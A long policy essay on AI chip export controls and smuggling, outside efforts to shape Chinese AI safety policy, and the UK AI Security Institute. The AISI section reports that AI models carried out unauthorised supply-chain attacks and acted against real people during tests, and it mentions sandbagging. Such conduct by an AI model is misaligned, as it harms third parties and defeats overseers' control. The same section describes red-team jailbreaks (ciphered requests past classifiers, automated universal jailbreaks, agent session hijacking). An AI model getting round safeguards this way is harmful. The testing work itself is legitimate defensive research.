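Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

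### The case for acting at the source

Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, and chips can't be copied like files. Nvidia and a few other companies design nearly all of the good ones, and the manufacturers depend on American technology. The US government can therefore set terms for more than a hundred countries by regulating a handful of companies, without waiting for other countries to legislate. Someone who improved one clause of the diffusion rule in 2024 could have changed the security of data centres in many countries, including Poland and Indonesia. No project in a recipient state could have affected so many countries.

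However, this reach depends on one government's wishes. The next administration abandoned the rule after four months, along with all its conditions on recipients. A funder considering similar work in Washington should account for the chance that the same president or the next one will reverse any resulting policy.

Chip controls also do little against criminals who run downloaded models on a few chips. BIS never intended to stop such use, and it let any buyer outside the embargoed countries import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The controls mostly affect governments and large companies that want to train their own models.

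### Smuggling

Every estimate of chip smuggling relies on indirect evidence, because smugglers hide what they do. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Exporters hiding shipments would have more reason to misdeclare them in Malaysia than importers would in China. But trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as when goods pass through a third port or two customs services classify them differently. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling on that scale but does not prove it.

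*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China over the same two years, enough for one or two of the world's leading AI supercomputers as of early 2026. If a chip and its share of a server cost $30,000 to $40,000, the Malaysian gap would account for 80,000 to 107,000 chips, or about a fifth of that total. The two figures can both be right if most of the chips took other routes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company ownership to trace several of these routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

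*No Red Flags*, by the semiconductor analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), gives the highest estimate, with the analysts' own data putting more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. That would be roughly 750,000 to a million chips, at 1.4 to 2 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server and cooling. Chips that arrived in 2026 may explain part of the gap between this estimate and the lower ones. I would not treat any of these numbers as accurate to within a factor of two, but all of them imply that the leak is large.

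Without the controls, Chinese companies would have bought chips openly and probably in much greater numbers, so a large leak does not mean the controls failed. Leading Chinese models have stayed about six or seven months behind the best American ones, and tighter enforcement might widen the gap. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months. Two or three extra months would matter mainly if advanced AI arrives soon.

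### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could legally rent one in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this gap to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. BIS reaffirmed this view in 2014, before anyone was training large language models. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

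The new rule narrows this gap but doesn't close it. The threshold applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres networked to work as one, so a Chinese company could stay under it by renting 700 H100s at each of a dozen unconnected sites. That would work poorly for training one large model but well for serving an existing one to customers. BIS also depends on exporters knowing who will use the chips, and some recipient countries do not require data centres to disclose this.

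### Chinese chips and unhappy partners

Export controls give Chinese buyers a reason to use Chinese chips. Mills reports that Nvidia's share of China's AI server market fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, when domestic makers held 41%. Some of that shift would have happened anyway, since Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and market share doesn't measure quality. But the more good chips Chinese companies make, the less the United States can withhold by refusing a licence. Chinese companies may eventually export chips too, and countries that resent American terms could then buy from them instead.

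American officials weaken the export controls when they treat them as something to bargain with. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, contrasts a transactional approach to China with robust enforcement and predicts something in between. Enforcement has been uneven even for approved sales. Mills reports that the Commerce Department approved the sale of H200 chips to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a fund on the department's blacklist.

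### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia is the clearest example of a recipient state that acted on its own. On 14 July 2025, two months after Washington dropped the diffusion rule, Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) announced in *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) that anyone who exported these chips or moved them through the country would need a permit. The requirement took effect the same day under a catch-all clause in a 2010 act on goods that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

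Using the catch-all clause let Malaysia introduce the rule quickly but made it narrow. Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) explains that, on a plain reading, exporters must give 30 days' notice only if they know or suspect that the chips will support weapons of mass destruction. A smuggler who sends servers to a Chinese internet company could claim to have no such suspicion. The directive is stricter in other respects. It covers advanced chips from any country, though the ministry's statement mentions only American ones, and a company that knowingly breaks it faces a fine of up to 20 million ringgit, or roughly $5 million.

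The ministry left out the parts that would have cost Malaysia most. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that importing AI chips needs no licence and that data centres don't have to disclose their end users. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia caps its cloud partners' Chinese business at 49%, which may be why the share is about half. Data centres made up 43.9% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, so the government has a strong reason not to ask who is renting the chips. It has less to lose from policing re-exports, which earn the country very little.

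Relying on recipients has a general weakness. They will readily adopt rules that protect them, such as better hospital security, but keeping chips from China mainly benefits the United States while the recipients bear the burden.

The American licence requirement still applied to Malaysia in 2026 despite the permit rule. Before BIS published the new rule, bankers told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled. Shares in YTL Power, whose data-centre arm is an Nvidia partner, had already fallen by an eighth in a week. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts data-centre investment in the country since 2021 at nearly $100 billion.

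### Cost, speed and reach

| | American chip controls | Malaysia's permit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Worldwide, with caps on about 120 countries in the 2025 version | Chips that leave or pass through one country |
| Preparation | About a year of work across departments for the diffusion rule | One directive under a 2010 law |
| Notice before taking effect | Four months for the diffusion rule, which never reached that date; three days in November 2026 | None |
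| Who pays | Nvidia and its rivals, and data-centre builders abroad | Malaysian exporters and officials |
| Largest gap | Smuggling, and rented chips below the threshold | Exporters who suspect no link to weapons, and all rented chips |

Neither approach is always faster. Malaysia could act in one day because its parliament had given the ministry a broad power 15 years earlier, and Washington could act in three days because Congress had given the Commerce Department similar power. Yet BIS took four years after its first chip controls to deal with rented chips, even though the gap had been obvious since a 2009 opinion.

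US export controls reach much further than rules made by the countries that receive the chips, and for frontier-scale training there is no substitute for them. The recipient countries' rules work better where the harm comes from many small users or where the regulator has to inspect something in person.

### Where each needs the other

Both governments have to act to stop smuggling. American officials can refuse export licences but can't open containers in Malaysian ports, and the Malaysian customs officers who can open them don't know who bought the chips. On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that his officials were struggling to enforce the new American rule without records of the buyers, and he asked Washington for the names of the importing companies (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). Two weeks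 earlier he was still waiting for official notice of the rule's requirements so that he could notify 117 approved data-centre projects (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). Singapore's authorities made the same complaint, telling the press that they had received limited help from their American counterparts when they investigated Megaspeed in 2025.

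Better information might come from the chips themselves. Tavenner describes growing interest among American policymakers in location verification, which uses technical methods to check where a chip is. This would help customs officers in countries willing to act on the results, while elsewhere it would mainly help Washington decide whom to stop supplying.

Under the diffusion rule, a government could get its cap doubled by giving security assurances, which was a simple way to reward cooperation. Under the November 2026 rule, Malaysia gets no comparable reward for tightening its own law. Restoring such an incentive would take work in Washington, and it would be effective only if governments could keep the promises they made.

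A donor who cares about chip controls has no reason to spread money over 120 countries, because chips go to China through a few trading and data-centre hubs such as Malaysia and Singapore. A small team of trade lawyers in Kuala Lumpur could draft a rule requiring data centres to identify their largest customers, for far less than a campaign for a new federal law would cost. The data-centre industry, which earns much of its income from Chinese tenants, would oppose the rule, and Malaysian officials would still need the Commerce Department's records to check what the data centres report.

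## Attempts from outside to influence Chinese AI safety policy

Persuasion, if it works, changes what Chinese developers choose to build and how carefully they test it, whereas chip controls limit what they can build. China is the only frontier state besides the United States, so anyone who worries about misalignment has a reason to try persuasion. But foreigners can't lobby the National People's Congress the way they lobby the US Congress, and China has no opposition party to take up the cause, so outsiders have relied on meetings between scientists, joint research, grants and official talks.

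### The scientists' dialogues

The best-known effort is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a track-two dialogue, meaning talks between scientists or former officials rather than government negotiators. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University convened the first meeting in October 2023, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), an announcement by the research organisation FAR.AI. Zhang had been president of the Chinese internet company Baidu.

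The group has met four times and issued a statement each time. At the first meeting, near Oxford, the scientists called for global action. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines for AI systems, including a ban on systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. In Venice that September they described AI safety as a global public good and presented their statement to policy experts, including former heads of state. In Shanghai in July 2025 they agreed that some systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

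Many of the same people attend each dialogue. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, FAR.AI's list of participants, shows that Yao signed the first three statements and that Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, signed the second and third. Regular attendance builds trust, but it also means the dialogues mostly bring together people who already agree.

The Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues, began as a project inside FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* entry records grants for the dialogues of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026. The forum has probably had other donors, so its total funding is probably higher. The 2025 grant was about 0.05% of the $566 million that Manifund counted for AI safety that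 year.

Zhang makes the most direct claim of influence. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), FAR.AI's account of the Venice meeting, quotes him as saying that many governments, "including China", had used the dialogues' statements as a reference when writing policy. He is well placed to know, but he helped found the dialogues and named no policy. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, makes a similar claim in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), crediting track-two statements with informing later official negotiations. The only source it cites for this is a paper on promising topics for US–China talks.

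Supporters often compare the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits Pugwash with influencing several agreements, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the first Pugwash conference took place in 1957, six years before the test ban, and the Soviet Union and the United States signed only once their leaders wanted a treaty.

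### Other dialogues, joint papers and grants

Other groups also hold talks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, convenes track-two dialogues and worked on the survey by Bengio and colleagues. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) wrote a guide for organisers, *International AI safety dialogues*. They consider such dialogues a promising way to reduce large-scale risks from advanced AI, and base their advice on similar past events, research on track-two diplomacy and their own experience. They also warn that dialogues can do harm and suggest ways to avoid it. Heide later co-founded the Safe AI Forum, so the guide is partly a practitioner's view of his own work.

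Dialogues can help scientists in both countries reach a shared understanding of a risk, or produce proposals that officials may take up later. They can do harm if participants reveal methods for building more capable systems or come home under suspicion. Officials may also use a friendly joint statement to excuse having no policy.

Joint research is a less visible way to exert influence. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, discusses international AI summits and has Chinese co-authors including Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and two members of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Such a paper produces no commitments, but co-authors in Oxford and Beijing had to agree on its wording.

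Foreign money for Chinese safety groups is harder to trace than the cost of a meeting in Venice, which outsiders can estimate. Astralis doesn't publish its China spending, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's China spending went to a lab in Oxford, so outsiders can't tell what foreign donors have paid for inside China.

### Who makes the policy

The Chinese Communist Party's leaders set priorities through Central Committee decisions and speeches by Xi Jinping. Ministries turn these priorities into regulations, and standards committees work out the details that companies must follow. China still has no national law devoted to AI. The closest thing is a set of 2023 rules on generative AI, which requires companies to file their algorithms and pass security assessments.

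Several ministries share the work:

- The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency, coordinates industrial policy and has taken a public role in planning an AI law.
- The Cyberspace Administration polices online content and oversees the 2023 rules.
- The industry ministry had drawn up nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026 and was organising ethics reviews in several cities, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).
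- The market regulator promotes Chinese standards abroad. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) counts 29 general standards and 49 for particular uses, such as smart cities and manufacturing.

Most of this, such as a standard for smart water management, has little to do with frontier risks like models deceiving their developers. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has dealt with such risks most directly. It published an AI safety governance framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. According to 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance*, the second version acknowledges the danger of losing human control and of people misusing AI to obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. However, the framework is guidance, and companies are not legally required to follow it.

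Much of China's AI safety expertise is outside the ministries. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and an alignment group at Peking University publish safety research on frontier systems. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, with thresholds at which a developer should add safeguards or stop. A group of leading institutions set up the China AI Safety and Development Association in 2024. It brings together universities, companies and think tanks and acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

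Foreigners can meet these experts much more easily than they can meet a vice-minister. Their ideas therefore have to pass from a foreign scientist to a Chinese one, then to a standards committee or ministry, and perhaps to the Party's leaders. An idea can get lost or change at each step.

### Official talks, 2024 to 2026

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. They issued no joint statement, and Biden's officials never held a second round. An article on the website China-US Focus argued that unofficial dialogues still mattered because they could push the official talks to go deeper.

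| Date | Meeting | What came of it on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | No joint statement |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Only humans will control the launch of nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | A plan for a government dialogue on AI |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A channel for handling AI incidents |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Separate accounts, no joint text |

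The Chinese foreign ministry announced the new AI dialogue with the United States four days after Trump left Beijing in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). A Fudan University analysis cites a Wall Street Journal report that the two governments had narrowed their agenda to three risks, one of which was AI systems failing unexpectedly or escaping control. But they signed nothing on guardrails (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). DigiChina's specialist commentary *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* leaves open whether the new channels will lead anywhere.

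The September summit went a little further. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both governments announced the incident channel, which makes it firmer than most of their agreements on AI. Analysts saw no major breakthrough but thought working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Hours before he met Xi, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". In the Chinese account of the meeting, reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Trump called for more cooperation because AI concerns the future of humanity. The White House had not published an account by the next morning.

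After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, the two governments described different agreements. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military action by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military decisions. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The phrase "minimum guardrails", in the title of BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), appears in neither account. A week after the meeting,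 neither government had explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

At least in public, Washington is now more reluctant than Beijing about an agreement on AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump used the Shenzhen talks to warn that regulation could hamper innovation. Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. Someone who wants a US–China agreement may therefore find Washington harder to persuade. However, Xi can call for human control without giving anything up, and Chinese companies keep publishing the parameters of their best models.

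### November 2026 in Beijing

On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official from the planning agency, said that China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and set safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China Will Speed Up Basic, Comprehensive AI Legislation") reports that the justice minister promised in March to speed up research on such a law. Wang gave no date and published no draft. Scholars at Zhejiang University released a proposed text in October, which the ministries could use as a starting point, but outsiders cannot yet tell whether the law will mention loss of control.

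Two weeks later Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance") under the byline 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026). According to the essay, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what humans intended and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post "Trump on superintelligence" (November 2026).

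The passage looks deliberate, because Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?") repeated it on 27 November. It also marks a change of tone from June, when Hongqi Wengao's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The Stronger AI Gets, the More We Need What?"), an essay that Qiushi's website carried, described AI as a production tool with no consciousness and complained about public panic over machines replacing people.

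But the warning about survival takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan spends much more space on the gap between rich and poor countries, and on unnamed states that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. The essay's proposals are also cautious. Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Building a Fair Global AI Governance System Together"), which reprints them, calls for red lines and human control, but suggests that countries first build trust by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. A foreign diplomat who wanted to discuss runaway AI systems might be offered work on one of these subjects instead.

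### Tracing "loss of control"

Chinese officials use "control" in two senses, and only the newer one could have come from the dialogues. The older sense is that people should stay in charge of the machines they use. In 2021 an expert committee under the science ministry published ethical norms saying that people must be free to refuse an AI service or shut a system down, so that AI always remains under human control. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the phrase on 18 October 2023, the day the first scientists' dialogue opened. So when Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that AI must stay under human control, he was using a Chinese phrase that predates the dialogues.

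The newer sense is that an AI system might escape its developers through its own actions. Here the dates fit outside influence better.

| Date | Dialogues and related work | Chinese official texts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | First dialogue, near Oxford | Xi's initiative: AI must remain under human control |
| March 2024 | Beijing statement: no self-copying, no power-seeking | |
| July 2024 | | Central Committee decision lists AI among public safety risks |
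| September 2024 | Venice statement | TC260 framework: AI might replicate itself and seek power |
| July 2025 | Shanghai statement: systems already undermine control | |
| September 2025 | | Second TC260 framework: loss of human control |
| January 2026 | Zeng Yi on superintelligence in the People's Daily | |
| November 2026 | | Qiushi: signs of models escaping constraint |

TC260's first framework came out six months after the Beijing statement and describes the danger in similar terms, as systems that copy themselves, gather resources and try to take power from humans. Some participants in the dialogues also speak in official Chinese venues. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the first dialogue's statement. In January 2026 he discussed superintelligence in the Party's newspaper, in a conversation published as *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the World Is Watching Superintelligence";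 Peng and Zeng, 2026).

This doesn't prove that the dialogues caused the change. Self-replication and power-seeking had been standard topics in English-language AI safety papers for years, and Chinese researchers read those papers. The organizers also invited scientists who were already worried. Zeng had advised the government on AI ethics before 2023, and he might well have written the same things without going to Oxford.

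Chinese leaders also had their own reasons. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025), an opinion piece in favour of a US–China deal, notes that a 2024 Central Committee report lists AI beside biohazards and natural disasters. Its author had a motive to stress the point, but the report is real. The party censors the internet and monitors its own officials, so it needs little foreign persuasion to fear a technology it can't control. Events probably mattered too. In August 2026 a speech on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentioned worldwide alarm at models that could reportedly attack critical infrastructure. Qing Yuan wrote of AI-assisted attacks on the water and power systems of several cities that year. The June breach of an Australian Medicare portal by an OpenAI agent was public by September. Such news could have changed an editor's mind between June and November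 without any dialogue.

If Beijing had adopted a specific outside proposal, and not just a description of the danger, that would be better evidence of influence. The closest case is the incident channel of September 2026, which came two years after the Venice scientists asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies. But diplomats could have modeled the channel on the nuclear hotline that Moscow and Washington set up in 1963, without any suggestion from scientists.

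I think outsiders helped Chinese experts describe the danger and perhaps got that language into official texts some months sooner, though this is uncertain because so little of Chinese drafting is visible from outside. They probably did not make the leaders care. That would still be a good return on a few hundred thousand dollars if the texts go on to affect what DeepSeek or Moonshot does, but there is little sign of that so far.

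### What gets in the way

Since 2017, Chinese law has required foreign non-profits working in mainland China either to register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor, or to file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner. Chinese groups may not take money from foreign non-profits that have done neither. An American foundation can therefore pay for a meeting in Venice much more easily than for a salary in Beijing, which probably explains why the visible funding has gone to events and to researchers abroad.

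Working with Chinese institutions carries a political risk in the United States. Just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, and prosecutors charged the mayor of a Californian city with acting as an illegal agent of China (Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026)). In that climate, a think tank that co-writes papers with a state-backed Chinese laboratory should expect questions from Congress. If the questions damage its reputation, it may lose influence over American policy.

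Individuals also face consequences. 80,000 Hours cites Toner's warning that long stays in China, or close contact with Chinese nationals, can make it harder to get an American security clearance. Britain vets Chinese students who apply for postgraduate courses in AI. In 2021 China sanctioned Europe's leading think tank on China, MERICS, in response to European sanctions on Chinese officials. Chinese experts who spend too long abroad can lose access to some public jobs, including police jobs.

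Outside efforts can also pass on useful capabilities. Discussing published research, such as work on why a model might deceive its developers, gives away little, and Chinese developers are only six or seven months behind in any case. Explaining how to test a model for hacking skills is riskier because the same tests can help train a model to hack better. The risk is highest for people who go to work inside Chinese companies. 80,000 Hours still lists safety research at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot as an option, but warns that an employee might speed up the technology and make the race worse. People who help reach a compromise may also find that a government uses the result for surveillance.

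### The case for and against joining in

80,000 Hours recommends China-related safety work to people who are well suited to it. Its main argument is that safety is a global public good. A country that slows down to test its systems bears all the disadvantages of the delay, while everyone shares the benefit, so each country does too little. Coordination between rivals won't happen by itself, and growing Chinese interest in safety suggests that the problem is at least partly tractable. People who learn the language and the politics can also use that knowledge elsewhere if they don't end up working on AI.

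However, 80,000 Hours expects the typical person on this path to have little impact. To make a large difference, they must be in the right position when key decisions come up and have the judgement to push in the right direction. The dangers of AI must also turn out to be serious, and the coordination problem must be one that people can solve but wouldn't solve anyway. If each of these four conditions independently had an even chance, all four would hold about 6% of the time. These odds are illustrative, since 80,000 Hours gives no numbers and describes its own investigation as shallow. The other objection is that a clumsy newcomer can do lasting damage, for instance by acting alone in a way that makes officials distrust the whole field.

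80,000 Hours guessed that, as of 2021, fewer than 1,000 people worked full-time on AI governance, and that fewer than a tenth of them, or under 100 people, were trying to improve coordination between China and the West. The number has presumably grown, but few people combine fluent Chinese, technical knowledge and enough standing to get a response from officials. Few of these jobs formally require Chinese citizenship, though it matters most in those that involve working closely with the Chinese government. Foreigners have better chances in translation and research on cooperation, and in technical jobs since October 2025, when China introduced a more flexible visa for foreign scientists and engineers.

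If the discouraging record above means that extra effort in China achieves only a tenth as much as in the United States, China's best share in the first section's worked example falls from 16% to about 7%. The 2% that China-focused work received in the 2025 Survival and Flourishing round would be justified only if effort there achieved about a fortieth as much. That estimate seems too pessimistic for a country whose leading scientists attend the meetings and whose ruling party now publishes warnings about human extinction.

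Yet 7% of the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for 2026 is $130 million, or $1.3 million for each of 100 specialists. They couldn't spend that much well, and training more people takes years. If transformative AI is only two or three years away, a donor would do better to pay for more frequent meetings between people who already know each other, and to help the few who can work in both capitals stay employable there.

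## The UK AI Security Institute and its counterparts

Foreigners struggle to reach Chinese policymakers, but the leading American developers let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory, test their models, sometimes before release. AISI can't order a company to do anything, so its record gives a fair idea of how much influence a middle power can gain with public money and skilled staff.

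### From safety to security

In April 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on the most capable AI models. That November, at the time of the Bletchley summit, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says that governments could not write good AI policy until they understood the technology better, and that the institute would gather the evidence.

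In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government added that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), a critique on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls this a sharp turn in policy.

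The shift in focus affected work on misalignment less. AISI's founding document had already covered both safety and security, and the institute's work on loss of control grew after the name change. In November 2025, for example, it published tests for misaligned behaviour in three of Anthropic's Claude models, one of which it had examined before release.

### Money, staff and politics

UK AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100, including former senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By one estimate, there were 600 technical safety researchers worldwide in 2025, so UK AISI's team is equal to about a sixth of that total.

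The institute's budget was about £66 million a year in 2025. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an AI package in October 2026, and Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, puts AISI's share at £120 million. That is roughly $160 million, more than a quarter of what Manifund counted for AI safety in 2025, though the comparison is weaker if the money has to last several years. The government also quotes £500 million, but that covers cyber defences for schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing.

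Public funding exposes AISI to political risk. In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the department that housed it. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, or three generations of frontier models. AISI also changed directors within a year. The October funding suggests that ministers still value the institute.

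### Testing by invitation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* by Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director. The tests measure whether a model could help someone hack a network or make a chemical or biological weapon. Newer ones look for early signs that a model can copy itself or is sandbagging, which means hiding its abilities from testers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of results, found that performance in some areas doubled every eight months.

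The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times feature, describes how AISI's red team tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe after the testers used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. The newspaper agreed not to name the model.

AISI's access depends on goodwill and a few written agreements. Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere have signed memoranda with the British government committing them to work with AISI, and Google DeepMind shares data with it under a research partnership. Microsoft agreed to collaborate in May 2026. That month a minister told Parliament that AISI was one of the few laboratories in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies, according to Westminster Brief.

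None of this gives AISI legal authority. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether it would get binding regulatory functions, the minister stressed its commitment to scientific research (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A year later Burnham was still asking companies to be open about risks and offering them AISI's tests. AISI needs less cooperation to test Chinese open-weight models because it can download them.

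### What developers changed

The clearest results come from 2025 tests of safeguards against biological weapons. In *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, the lawyer Tom Whittaker describes how Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily worked with AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. AISI mentions in its update on the work that it had deep access to the companies' systems, which outside testers rarely get.

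Anthropic let the government testers attack its classifiers, filters that screen questions and answers for help with weapons. The testers got harmful requests past the filters by disguising them, for instance in cipher. They also found a universal jailbreak that the usual detection methods missed. Anthropic said it responded by restructuring the safeguard, because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

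AISI also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI said some of the reports led to engineering fixes. CAISI found that an attacker could take over a ChatGPT Agent user's session about half the time by combining two software flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

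These accounts come from the companies, which benefit from appearing responsive, but they are specific enough to be credible. Beaumont counts dozens of vulnerabilities from the biological tests alone. The main doubt is whether the companies would have found the same flaws anyway, since they use both their own testers and outside ones. Governments can add secret knowledge about weapons and hostile hackers, and they have no product to sell. It is hard to tell how many of the flaws were found because of these advantages.

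Repairs have not made the models secure. In February 2026 AISI published an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In June its testers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards within hours. Repeated testing probably makes misuse harder, but each new model needs its own tests.

AISI has found plenty of misaligned behaviour too, but there is less evidence that developers could correct it. In September it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people go on to install. AI agents had also taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking evaluation at AISI. AISI disclosed the incident, and in October published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted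 a supply-chain attack. According to its *Updates on AISI's work*, it has since tightened the security of its test systems, and more work remains.

AISI deserves credit for disclosing the incident. But if a laboratory with more than 100 technical staff could not contain a model under test, a new institute with a dozen will find it harder. A government that copies the British model needs secure computers and staff to monitor them before it gets access to the most dangerous systems.

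### The Alignment Project

AISI also pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. By February 2026, contributions from OpenAI, Microsoft and others had raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The average grant is around £450,000, and the largest are £1 million.

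Many of the researchers are new to the subject. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could govern AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. Two Stanford researchers are developing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might make a model's behaviour easier to predict. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

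All three examples are North American, so Britain gains influence over which questions good researchers work on. Pooling the money made that influence cheaper, and developers helped pay for independent research into the faults of their own products. A company could withhold its contribution next time, but it would struggle to steer a fund with over a dozen backers.

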